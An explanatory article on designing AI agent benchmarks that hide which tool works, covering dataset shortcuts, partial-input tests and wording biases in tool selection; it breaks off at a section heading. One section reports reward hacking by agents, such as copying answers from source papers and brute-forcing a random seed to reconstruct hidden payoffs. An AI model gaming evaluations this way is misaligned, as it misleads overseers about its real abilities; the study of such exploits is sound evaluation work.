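# Designing agent benchmarks that hide reliability cues and control surface wording

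## Why a benchmark hides which tool works

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks test whether an AI agent can learn from experience which of several similar tools works, and whether it notices when that changes. This problem arises in ordinary software, where the service behind a tool can break or change while the tool's description stays the same. An agent that keeps calling a broken tool makes no progress. To measure this learning, benchmark designers have to keep the answer out of everything the agent reads.

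An agent is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools. The model itself only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it instructions, tools and the session history, carries out the calls it writes, and feeds back the results. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, point out that the term has no settled definition, and their own also includes permissions, error recovery and much else. The narrower definition above is enough for discussing tool choice. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) similarly describes the harness as controlling what the model sees, which tools it may call and how observations come back.

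These details can change a score substantially. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison on 50 coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. They also note that small changes to a tool's description can alter what a model accomplishes.

A tool is a function that the agent can call, for instance to look up a calendar or draft an email. The model does not normally see the tool's code. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, each tool has a name, a schema that sets out the inputs it accepts, and usually a plain-language description. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP* (2026) varies these and the name of the server that offers the tool, because the model has nothing else to distinguish unfamiliar tools. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) treats description quality as the main factor in which tool the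 model selects when several servers do the same job. That is plausible for a first call. After a few calls the agent also has results, and a benchmark of learning tests whether those results affect its choice more than the wording does.

### A scheduling assistant with three sets of calendar tools

Suppose a user asks a scheduling assistant to find a 75-minute meeting slot on Tuesday morning for Hiroshi and Lena. The assistant can use any of three groups of calendar tools, A, B and C. Group A includes `calendar_lookup`, group B `meeting_slot_generator` and group C `slot_window_lookup`, all names from Ye's *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026). Every tool takes a list of participants and a range of dates, and returns free slots when it works.

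The tools are divided into three *tool groups*, and the tools in each group work or fail together. Only one group works at a time. A call to a tool in either of the other two returns a failure with no reason given. The agent can learn a group's *hidden reliability*, meaning whether it currently works, only by calling its tools. At some point in the session, the working group changes without announcement, in a change called a *shift*.

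Suppose group A has worked so far, group B now works instead, and ten more requests arrive before the next switch. One agent tries A on the first request, gets a failure, tries B, gets its slots, and uses B for the other nine requests. It makes eleven calls, ten of them to B.

A second agent never learns from a failed call. In this imaginary benchmark, however, the harness refreshes the tool descriptions at each shift, and B's description now begins with the word "updated". The second agent picks whichever tool has that word in its description, so all ten of its calls go to B.

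Both agents complete all ten requests, so they have the same *completion rate*, the fraction of turns in which the agent gets the task done even if it also called unreliable tools. A finer measure is the *target share*, the fraction of an agent's calls to competing tool groups that go to the reliable one, within one period after a shift. It doesn't help either, because the first agent scores 10/11, or about 0.91, while the second, which learned nothing, scores 1.

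Without the word, the second agent has no cue to follow. If it keeps using A, it completes none of the ten requests.

Following the word "updated" is a *shortcut*, a way to score well without the ability that the benchmark sets out to measure. It may be quite sensible, since in a real office a note that someone has just updated one of the calendar services would be worth heeding. The mistake is to publish the score as evidence of learning from failure, when an agent could have earned it by reading the word "updated".

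### Cues and preferences

A task's *surface wording* is its names, descriptions and phrasing, as distinct from what its tools do. Wording can distort the measurement in two ways, which designers need to distinguish because they require different fixes.

A *reliability cue* is anything, other than the result of a call, that indicates which option works. The word "updated" was a cue in the example because it moved to B when B began to work. A *wording preference* is a tendency to choose an option because of its name, description or position, whether or not it works. An agent might favour `meeting_slot_generator` because the user has asked for a meeting slot, even when the tool is broken.

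If the word "updated" stays in group B's description for the whole session, and groups A, B and C each work for one period of equal length, an agent that follows only that word is right in one period and wrong in two. This is no better than picking a group at random and never switching. Text that is the same before and after a shift cannot show the agent when the shift happened. It can still decide the first call, when the agent has no results to weigh against it. If the schedule starts with B, the agent will look well informed from the outset.

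Fixed descriptions can't reveal when reliability shifts from one group of tools to another, but they can hint at which group will work next. If the designer had named the three groups "primary", "backup" and "second backup" and made them reliable in that order, an agent would still need a failed call to discover that A had stopped working, but the labels would then point it to B. Keeping descriptions constant is a good rule, but designers still need to check them for such hints.

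A preference for certain wording distorts scores less visibly. In the shift from A to B, suppose two agents respond to failure equally well: both try A and leave it after one failure. The agent that prefers B's wording tries B next, for a target share of 10/11. The agent that prefers C's wording wastes a second call on C before trying B, so its share is 10/12, about 0.83. If the shift had gone to C, their scores would have been swapped. A designer can even out much of this effect by rotating which group works when, but rotation doesn't fix a cue that moves with the answer, which has to be removed from the text.

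A model can also stick with a first choice it made for an arbitrary reason. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) describes a game in which GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek chose to visit Planet X or Planet Y each round. In one condition, both planets yielded gold on a quarter of visits, so neither was better. Each model played 200 runs of 100 rounds per setting. On the first round, the models almost always chose X, which the prompt named first. Under the least random sampling settings, they then switched planets after an empty visit only 3% to 9% of the time, depending on the model. In at least 90% of runs, they made four fifths or more of their visits to a single planet.

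Over all runs, however, visits split fairly evenly between the two planets. The most uneven split was Gemini's, with 61% to Planet X. The initial preference for X shaped the models' first visits, but early luck probably decided much of what followed. The prompt also always listed X before Y, so the models may have preferred whichever planet came first, not the letter X. These are also older models, and the game involved no tools. The preference matters more for benchmark design in the condition where X gave a reward on three visits in four and Y on one in four. Starting with X sped up the models' convergence on the better planet, so a preference unrelated to learning made them appear to learn faster.

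User messages, unlike descriptions, change on every turn, so their wording can reveal which tool currently works. Suppose someone wrote the scheduling assistant's requests in three batches, one for each period, and the third batch often uses phrases like "find a window on Tuesday". The tool that works in that period is `slot_window_lookup`, so an agent that matches words in the request to words in tool names will move to group C on the first request after the shift, before any call has failed. If the wording of the other batches also matches the tools that work in their periods, the agent will switch correctly at every shift and keep a high score to the end of the session. No single message would look suspicious to a reviewer, since "window" is an ordinary word for a gap in a diary. The leak occurs because the batches change on the same schedule as the working tools. Anything else the harness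 changes during the session, including the order in which it lists the tools, can leak in the same way.

A benchmark has *cue neutrality* if no text shown to the agent points to the reliable option. If there are three groups, each equally likely to be the working one, a person who reads the complete text of a session with every call result blanked out should guess the working group correctly about a third of the time at each turn. Three descriptions can all be neutral in this sense while one is still more inviting than the others.

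### The human tests behind the design

Psychologists had been giving people tests with unannounced changes for decades before anyone tried them on language models. The best known is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Grant and Berg devised in 1948. A person matches each card in a pack to one of four key cards. In the computerised version in *Assessing the role of attentional inhibition and cognitive flexibility*, the key cards show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow squares and four blue circles. A card with three green triangles could go with the first by form, the second by colour or the third by number. The person isn't told which of these counts, only whether each match was right or wrong, and after ten right answers in a row the rule changes without warning.

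The cards are a good model of cue neutrality. All three features are visible and nothing marks one of them as the rule, so studying a card more closely doesn't reveal which one it is.

In the standard form, described in *The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and the cognitive assessment* (Nyhus and Barceló, 2009), a person sorts up to 128 cards, and the test ends early if they work through six rules. Grant and Berg wanted an index of abstract reasoning, concept formation and the response to changing conditions. The score that later attracted the most attention counts perseverative errors, in which a person keeps sorting by a rule that has stopped working. In 1963 the neuropsychologist Brenda Milner found more of these errors in patients whose epilepsy arose in one part of the frontal lobes than in patients whose epilepsy arose elsewhere, and clinicians came to treat the test as a marker of frontal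 damage. Nyhus and Barceló conclude that it is a poor marker. The task draws on several abilities at once, so damage in other parts of the brain lowers scores too.

They also distinguish two kinds of wrong answer. Someone who drops the old rule and then tries the wrong one of the two remaining rules makes what they call an efficient error, which is an unavoidable part of searching. Someone who finds the new rule and then loses track of it makes a distraction error. The scheduling assistant makes an efficient error if it tries C before B after A has failed, and a distraction error if it settles on B and then drifts back to A, but target share counts both errors the same way.

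Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave the card test to language models. All except DeepSeek needed fewer rounds than people did to complete the first rule. The first rule comes before any shift, so this result measures how quickly the models find a rule.

Reversal learning is simpler. In the classic procedure, reviewed in *The neural basis of reversal learning* (Izquierdo, Brigman and colleagues, 2017), a person, monkey or rat chooses between two pictures or places, one of which is always rewarded and the other never. Once the subject reliably chooses the rewarded one, the experimenter swaps the rewards and measures how long the subject takes to switch. Researchers long thought that this mainly measured inhibition, the ability to hold back an old response. Izquierdo and colleagues argue for a broader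 reading, in which subjects learn from rewards and their absence, estimate how likely a reversal is, and form some idea of how the task is structured.

Neither test announces the change, because noticing it is part of what the tests measure. *Fronto-temporal white matter connectivity predicts reversal learning errors* explains that people do not realise at once that a reversal has happened, so they keep favouring the old choice for a while. The point is to see how they move away from it. With a warning, they would only have to search for the new answer. If the test named that answer, they would only have to follow an instruction.

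Soltani and Izquierdo (2019), in *Adaptive learning under expected and unexpected uncertainty*, make the same point by separating variation a learner should ignore from variation that may call for a change in behavior. They call the first expected uncertainty and the second unexpected uncertainty. A commuter has no reason to change route after a small random delay, but unusually slow traffic may mean a closed road. On one strict theoretical view, only the first reversal in an experiment is unexpected, because anyone who has experienced one can expect another. Soltani and Izquierdo find that definition impractical because nobody can tell when reversals stop being surprising. The strict view is still relevant to long agent sessions, where the third or fourth shift may partly test whether the agent has learned that shifts happen.

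Many experiments with people add noise to the rewards for a related reason. In *Identification of conserved frontal neurophysiological markers of cognitive flexibility*, 54 people completed 300 trials with rewards on an 80%/20% schedule, and the better option changed after eight correct choices in a row. Because one bad outcome didn't prove that the better option had changed, people had to consider several outcomes together.

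The scheduling assistant's unannounced changes and minimal feedback come from the card test. Otherwise, it is closer to reversal learning with three options, since the agent picks a tool group directly and has no abstract rule to work out. There is also no noise: the working group always works and the others always fail, so a single failure is conclusive. An agent can therefore do very well by staying with the group that last worked and switching when it fails. This strategy relies entirely on the results of calls, so it isn't a shortcut, but it requires only modest skill. An agent using it wastes at most two calls at each shift, one on the old group and perhaps one on a wrong guess.

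## How shortcuts enter benchmarks

The word "updated" in the calendar example was put there on purpose, but most shortcuts get into benchmarks by accident. The people or programs that write a benchmark repeat patterns, and sometimes a pattern correlates with the right answers, so a model can learn it as a shortcut. Researchers first studied this closely in language datasets, some years before anyone was benchmarking agents.

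### Writers' habits

In natural language inference, a model reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The best-known dataset for the task, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs. Its makers showed online workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each of the three labels.

Labels in natural language inference describe how a hypothesis relates to a premise, so the hypothesis alone should not be enough to predict them. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it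 scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

The classifier relied on the workers' writing habits. To contradict a caption, many workers negated it or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. To write something that followed from the caption, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For the neutral label, they often added a purpose or a cause, which made those sentences longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their example paired "Two dogs are running through a field" with "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of hypotheses that follow from their premise.

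A reviewer who checks items one by one will miss the problem, because none of these sentences is a mistake on its own and it is only visible across thousands of them.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model did better than guessing the most common label on six of them. The largest gain was on SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. Datasets whose hypotheses people had written from scratch showed the biggest relative gains, but how a dataset was made was a poor guide to whether its hypotheses give away the labels. On one dataset that a program had generated from templates, the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models that had both sentences (80.6%). On another dataset, generated by similar means, it did no better than guessing the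 most common label.

Many designers now ask a language model to write their test items, which replaces the workers' habits with the model's. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on inference data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models share some habits. If one model writes the tool descriptions and a different model checks them, the check may not be independent.

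### An argument test that fell to chance

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) contains the clearest case of a score that disappeared once the cues were balanced. Each test item had a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate assumptions, only one of which made the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim was that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason was that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption was that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one was that they all do.

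BERT, a leading language model at the time, reached 77% in its best run, three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao then trained it on the assumptions alone, with no claim or reason, and it reached 71% in its best run. Much of the signal came from small words such as "not", which appeared in just one of the two assumptions in 64% of items. In those items, the assumption with "not" was correct 61% of the time.

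To remove the signal, they added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the right answer switched. For example, when the claim becomes that Google is a harmful monopoly, the right assumption becomes that every other search engine redirects to Google. Each assumption was now right in one version and wrong in the other, so its wording could no longer indicate the answer. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, which is chance.

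That result came from models trained on the original items. When Niven and Kao also trained on the negated copies, scores rose above chance again, because the models found patterns in how claims and assumptions were combined. Balancing one part of the text had not removed those patterns.

Balancing avoids a problem with deleting the easy items, an approach that Gururangan and colleagues considered and mostly advised against. If a designer removes every contradiction that contains the word "no", the word remains mainly in the other two classes and becomes a new cue that the answer is not contradiction. Rotating which tool group works follows the same logic as Niven and Kao's negated copies, because it keeps the wording but stops it from favouring any answer over the whole schedule.

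### Withholding what should be necessary

All these studies rely on a *partial-input test*, in which researchers withhold something the task should require and check whether the model still scores well. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the usual steps in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. Researchers choose which part of the input to keep, remove the rest from every training and test example, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and score it on the reduced test set. With current language models, they often skip the training and prompt the model with only the chosen part of the input.

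A high score from a partial-input model shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a model given the full input uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They selected items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had got right, then rewrote the context so that the correct label changed while the sentence containing the cue stayed the same. In one item, they changed a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding an ox across the Sahara, which made the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert true instead of false. A model relying only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer.

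On 600 such items, a model trained on both sentences mostly gave the new answer. Its accuracy was between 75% and 90% for seven of the eight kinds of edit, but only 42% for the change from neutral to "follows". So the model was using the context, though not reliably enough to rule out some dependence on the cues.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that read the record of a failed agent run and identify where it went wrong. The test moves a cue within the record but not the error, so any change in the answer must come from the cue. A designer could do the same with the scheduling assistant by moving the word "updated" to group C while B remains the group that works, so that an agent that relies on that word will choose C.

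In some benchmarks, a high partial-input score isn't a flaw. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models the answer options from multiple-choice tests without the questions. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a set of school science questions. Some of the models' written reasoning was shallow, as when one picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time.

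*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a stricter test that counts a shortcut only when models pick the right option without also recovering the question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this cut the proportion of suspect items from 83% to 6%. A language model judges whether the recovered question matches the original, and it agreed with a human on 82% of a validation sample.

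A model that reconstructs a science question from its answer options has shown some knowledge of science, which is what the test is meant to measure. This defence of shortcuts does not apply to a benchmark of hidden reliability, because an agent can work out from the text which calendar tools are running without showing that it can learn from failed calls.

A low partial-input score doesn't rule out shortcuts. Feng and colleagues showed this by building datasets with a trivial cue that a partial-input test can't find. They assigned code words to the two sentences so that A in the premise with B in the hypothesis meant "follows", A with F meant "contradicts" and A with D meant "neutral", with similar combinations for other letters. Every code word appeared equally often with every label, so neither sentence alone helped predict the label. A model given both could get the label from the code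 words without understanding either sentence.

Milder versions of these shortcuts also occur in real data. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1% on SNLI. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, solving 15% of the items that had looked safe because the first model got them wrong. One of these items paired the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" with the noun "camera". People in captions that mention cameras tend to be smiling, so the noun pointed to a contradiction.

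The leak through the word "window" in the scheduling assistant comes from the match between the requests and the tool names, so a test that kept only the requests or only the tool names would miss it too.

### Training on the test set

Current benchmarks have the same problem, complicated by how much today's models know. *MedQA-MM* (2026) examines medical questions that come with an image. Across 13 model configurations, average accuracy was 62.6% with the full input, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. Models kept most of their score without the image, but it is unclear from these figures whether they relied on a careless regularity in the questions or on medical knowledge that made the image unnecessary.

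Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a way for designers to tell them apart when auditing a benchmark before release. They split the test set into five parts, fine-tune a small language model on the questions and answers from four parts with the images or videos withheld, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, so that every question is answered by a model that wasn't trained on it. They then subtract the model's score before any fine-tuning. The difference estimates how much the model can gain from patterns in the test set itself.

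On VSI-Bench, which asks about distances, sizes and counts in videos of rooms, fine-tuning raised the model's score without video from 24.7 to 42.7. The model could learn simple patterns, such as "2" being the answer to more than half of the counting questions. In CV-Bench, a similar test that also showed a large gain, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mentioned them. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, fine-tuning made almost no difference, even though GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. It seems to get those right from what it already knew.

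A model doesn't need access to the test set to pick up such patterns. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. The model's score on the real test rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it, so most of the apparent improvement in spatial understanding didn't require the video. A public session generator creates an equivalent risk for an agent benchmark, because an agent trained on its output could learn the usual order of the shifts even if every session in the test is new.

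Finding the patterns is easier than removing them. Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to delete 54% of VSI-Bench's questions. The fine-tuned model's score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. Deleting the same number of questions at random left the gap between the two scores unchanged, so the filters were removing questions that the patterns helped the model answer. The filters also changed what the benchmark covers, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues did not repeat their test on the reduced set, and they warn that pruning can create new patterns.

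Repairing a benchmark can also cause other kinds of damage. Balepur and colleagues audited MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular knowledge test whose makers added wrong options written by a language model. They estimated that the share of items in which an option marked wrong was right rose from 10% to 22%. In one item, the correct answer was "zero" and one of the added options was "does not change". Scores fell as intended, but partly because some questions now had more than one right answer.

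Scoring can also let a shortcut through, even when the text of the question contains no shortcut. A grader that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a correct answer however the model reached it. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for correct answers to science problems that models had reached by numerical search, guessing or trying out candidates, without the derivation the problem was meant to test. The rate of such answers was 2.2% on common problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

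### What changes with agents

Agent benchmarks can contain shortcuts too. In some of them, a model reads a failed run and names the decisive step, meaning the one that caused the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, replaying the run could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. For the rest, the labellers had followed a convention. Where few failures have a real decisive step, the labelled step is nearly always where the agent gave up, so a rule that always names the last step almost always matches the label. Among the failures with a confirmed step, rules based on position did little better than chance.

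Agents also have more ways to find an answer because they can open files, search the web, submit attempts and read the errors. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest account so far of how this goes wrong, and presents HackDetect, a procedure for auditing completed agent runs.

A failure can be divided into three steps: the benchmark exposes a shortcut, the agent exploits it, and the score then misleads by overstating the ability that the benchmark claims to measure. Separating these steps prevents hasty accusations. In one programming task, the agent could have returned the expected result from files within its reach, but it ignored them and wrote a genuine solution. The shortcut was exposed, but the score was not misleading. A score can also mislead when the agent has not exploited anything. In a summarising task, an agent read a book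 chapter and stopped without writing anything, and the grader gave the empty submission full marks.

Shao and colleagues trace exposures to five sources. The table gives an example of each from their work and an invented equivalent for the scheduling assistant.

| Exposure source | Reported case | Equivalent in the scheduling assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Answer source | A software-repair task came from a public project, and the agent copied the fix from the project's history | A public copy of the benchmark lists the working group for each period |
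| Hidden state | The corrected code and the hidden tests were in the agent's workspace | The harness keeps its schedule in a file that the agent can open |
| Generation mechanism | A program listed variables in causal order, which gave away the direction of every cause | Every session makes A, B and C reliable in that order |
| Interaction feedback | An agent worked out hidden target values from error reports over more than 400 submissions | A broken tool's error message varies with the group that now works |
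| Evaluation pipeline | The grader gave full marks to an empty submission | The scorer counts a request as complete without checking the slots |

Feedback needs particular care in a benchmark that hides reliability cues, because the agent is supposed to learn from the results of its calls. The designer has to decide how much a failed call should reveal and make sure it reveals no more.

Patterns in how a task is generated can defeat a test of learning. Shao and colleagues describe an online bandit task, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, much like the two-planet game in the previous section. The harness drew its random numbers from a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence. One agent tried about 200,000 seeds until it found the one that reproduced the first round. It then rebuilt the hidden payoffs and chose the best option every time. It scored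 1.0, while a genuine strategy scored about 0.4. Reviewing the task's wording would not have caught this, and the submitted code opened no private file and looked like a good learning algorithm. The researchers constructed this attack as a probe, so it shows that such an attack can work but not how often agents attempt one.

### How far to trust the audit

HackDetect starts from the saved record of a run: the task description, the agent's actions, its submission and the grader's output. Software first picks out suspicious events, such as a read from a private folder. A language model then judges them one at a time. It can open the saved files but can't run anything, and it must identify what the benchmark exposed, whether the agent used it and whether the result earned credit. A final check confirms that the evidence the model cites exists and supports its findings.

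Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. They reported problems in 331 of 494 runs on Frontier Science, a set of research problems from OpenAI, and in 24 of 36 on AutoLab, which sets long research and engineering tasks. The rate of reported problems was below 22% on every other benchmark and zero on several.

The Frontier Science figure of 67.0% covers only runs that passed. The audit flagged about a third of all 960 attempts, and most of the flagged runs had found the paper behind the problem and copied from it. AutoLab's 24 are tasks with an exposure, and the agent did the work honestly in several of them, so they don't show reward hacking in two thirds of tasks. Five of the other benchmarks contributed only runs that already looked suspicious, so their rates don't represent the benchmarks as a whole.

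Using a model as judge adds some uncertainty. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, the judge caught 29 of the 38 that copied from a source and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine derivations. Because it missed 9 runs and wrongly flagged only 2, the Frontier Science count is more likely to be too low than too high. The judge also matched all 21 human labels on a sample from MLS-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. However, these are small samples from two benchmarks, and the judge's settings varied between batches. The default judge, GPT-5.5, was also one of the two models whose Frontier Science runs were audited. Its runs had a slightly lower rate of misleading scores than those of the other model, Kimi-k2.6 (65.0% against 69.7%). That difference is within the margin of error, but a judge from a third developer would have been a better choice.

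A bigger worry is that some shortcuts never reach the judge. In the audits with complete records, 303 of 352 misleading scores came from exposed answers and only 7 from generator patterns. Shao and colleagues also rate exposed answers as the easiest kind to detect and generator patterns as the hardest, and conclude that the common exposures are the easy ones to find. An audit that missed most of the hard cases would produce the same numbers, so it is risky to treat the rarity of generator patterns as a fact about agents.

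The gap, G, measures a shortcut's effect as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. In the task with variables in causal order, using the order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, so G was 0.621. The reported range of G, 0.45 to 1.00, rests on five cases. One is the empty submission, one is the constructed causal-order probe, and two use figures published by the makers of another benchmark, EdgeBench. The fifth, from Frontier Science, is 0.447, which equals the difference between the average score of runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and the average of the rest (0.403). If G was calculated from those averages, it compares runs with different outcomes, which may have differed in more than their use of the paper. The five cases show that inflation can be severe, but they provide little evidence of its usual size.

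Good comparison scores are scarce because most agent benchmarks are hard to rerun with a single shortcut removed. This is easy in a small artificial environment, where the designer of the scheduling assistant can delete the word "updated" and run the same session again. The agent that followed the word drops from a target share of 1 to 0, so its G is 1. The agent that learned from its failed call has a target share of 10/11 in both runs, so its G is 0.

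## What names, descriptions and positions do to tool choice

Deleting the word "updated" from the calendar tools removes a reliability cue, but the agent still has to pick a group of tools for its first call, and another if that one fails. Until it has results, it can choose only by the text and order of the list. Several teams have measured how much these affect a model's choice between tools that do the same job, and the effects are large enough that a benchmark designer has to control both text and order.

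### Editing one description

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took test cases from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, where a model answers a user's request by calling a function with the right inputs. Each case came with one tool, and they added a copy with an edited description and a different digit at the end of its name, so the model had two tools that did the same thing. They ran every pair in both orders, which made 516 cases for each edit, and counted how often the model called each tool correctly.

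The table gives the ratio of correct use of the edited copy to correct use of the original for the two models studied most closely. A ratio of 1 means the edit made no difference.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool the most effective for its purpose and adds that it "should be called whenever possible" | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Adds "This function is actively maintained" | 4.28 | 1.76 |
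| Adds an example of use | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Makes the description longer | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Adds "Trusted by OpenAI" | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| Adds "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide" | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Uses a professional tone | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Uses a casual tone | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| Adds a translation | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| Combines the first six edits | 12.19 | 11.22 |

With the combined edit, GPT-4.1 correctly called the edited copy in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%. Much of that gap probably comes from the first edit, which is as much an instruction as a description, so a model trained to follow instructions may simply be following it.

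The claim that a tool is actively maintained bears more directly on hidden reliability, because maintenance is a reason to expect a tool to work. The claim affected GPT-4.1's choices far more than Qwen2.5-7B's. In a wider test of ten models, o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, correctly called the "maintained" copy in 83.8% of cases and the original in 1.7%. Adding the claim to only one calendar tool's description would largely determine which calendar tool o4-mini called first.

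The same edit also affected models differently. With o4-mini, the first edit had an advantage of 17 to 1, averaged over contests with all the other versions of a description. With ToolACE-2-8B, a small open model, the advantage was only 2 to 1. The combined edit, which did so well with GPT-4.1, only narrowly beat the original with o4-mini (45.4% to 37.8%). A designer therefore can't measure a phrase's effect on one model and use it to correct another model's scores.

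All ten of these models have been superseded, but newer ones also respond to praise. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. The two tools in each pair had the same function, but one description added praise with no checkable claim: a superlative, a mention of popularity, an expert endorsement, a promise of delighted users, or all four. All four together raised the praised tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini, and a superlative alone raised it by 31 and 39 points. The mini figures come from only three kinds of task.

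Praise made nano more likely to choose even tools that couldn't do the job. When a tool's numeric limit was too small for the request, such as 5 MB for a 300 MB file, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51%. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise. Wording stops influencing the choice when the text makes the right tool obvious, but a designer who hides reliability deliberately keeps the text from doing so.

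Telling the agent to be sceptical does not reliably reduce the effect of sales copy. In exploratory runs with five models, Wang added a system prompt warning that some tools were commercial partners. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 became noticeably less likely to pick the tool with the sales copy.

### How unevenly models choose among five tools

Ordinary differences between tool descriptions also produce strong preferences, even without deliberate attempts to sway the model like the edits above. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) found this in *BiasBusters*, using real tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. They assembled ten clusters of five tools, each covering one task such as weather forecasting or translation. They used text similarity to find candidates and removed any that didn't fit, first with GPT-4 and then by hand.

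GPT-4 also wrote 100 requests per cluster that all five tools could serve. The researchers read all 1,000 and removed any that favoured one provider. They gave each model each remaining request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once. The model could make at most one call each time.

A model with no preference would give each of the five tools a fifth of its calls. The researchers measured the departure from this even split as a total variation distance:

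δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Here K is the number of tools, Pᵢ is the share of calls that went to tool i, and the sum runs over all K tools. Suppose a model made 500 calls in one cluster, and its five tools received 250, 100, 75, 50 and 25. The shares are 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. They differ from the even share of 0.20 by 0.30, 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, which adds up to 0.60. Half of that is 0.30, so 30% of the calls would have to move from the favourite to other tools to make the split even. With five tools, the largest possible value is 0.8, which occurs when one tool gets every call.

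The same formula gives position bias if Pᵢ is the share of calls to the tool in position i. Blankenstein and colleagues report both measures, averaged over the ten clusters.

| Model | Tool bias | Position bias | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
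| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

The average is harder to interpret than its two parts. A model that always calls the first tool on the list has a position bias of 0.8 and a tool bias of 0, because the rotation puts every tool first equally often. For a model that always calls the same tool, the two scores are swapped. Both models average 0.4, so the 0.377 of DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini is close to what a model would get by following either rule. Which part is large matters to a benchmark designer because reordering the list can even out position bias but not tool bias.

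Most of the models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen3 235B) tended to favour the same tools, while GPT-3.5-turbo and ToolLLaMA chose differently. If one of three calendar groups has the most inviting description, testing more models won't average the effect away, because most of them will probably favour that group. This may have little effect on how models with the same preference rank against each other, but it will distort their scores and give a model with different preferences an advantage or disadvantage unrelated to learning.

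To reduce bias in tool choice, Blankenstein and colleagues have a small model list the tools that can do the job and then pick one at random. This cut the average bias of GPT-4.1 mini from 0.380 to 0.094. A benchmark of learning can't use this method, because it tests the agent's own choice of tool.

### Which parts of the text matter

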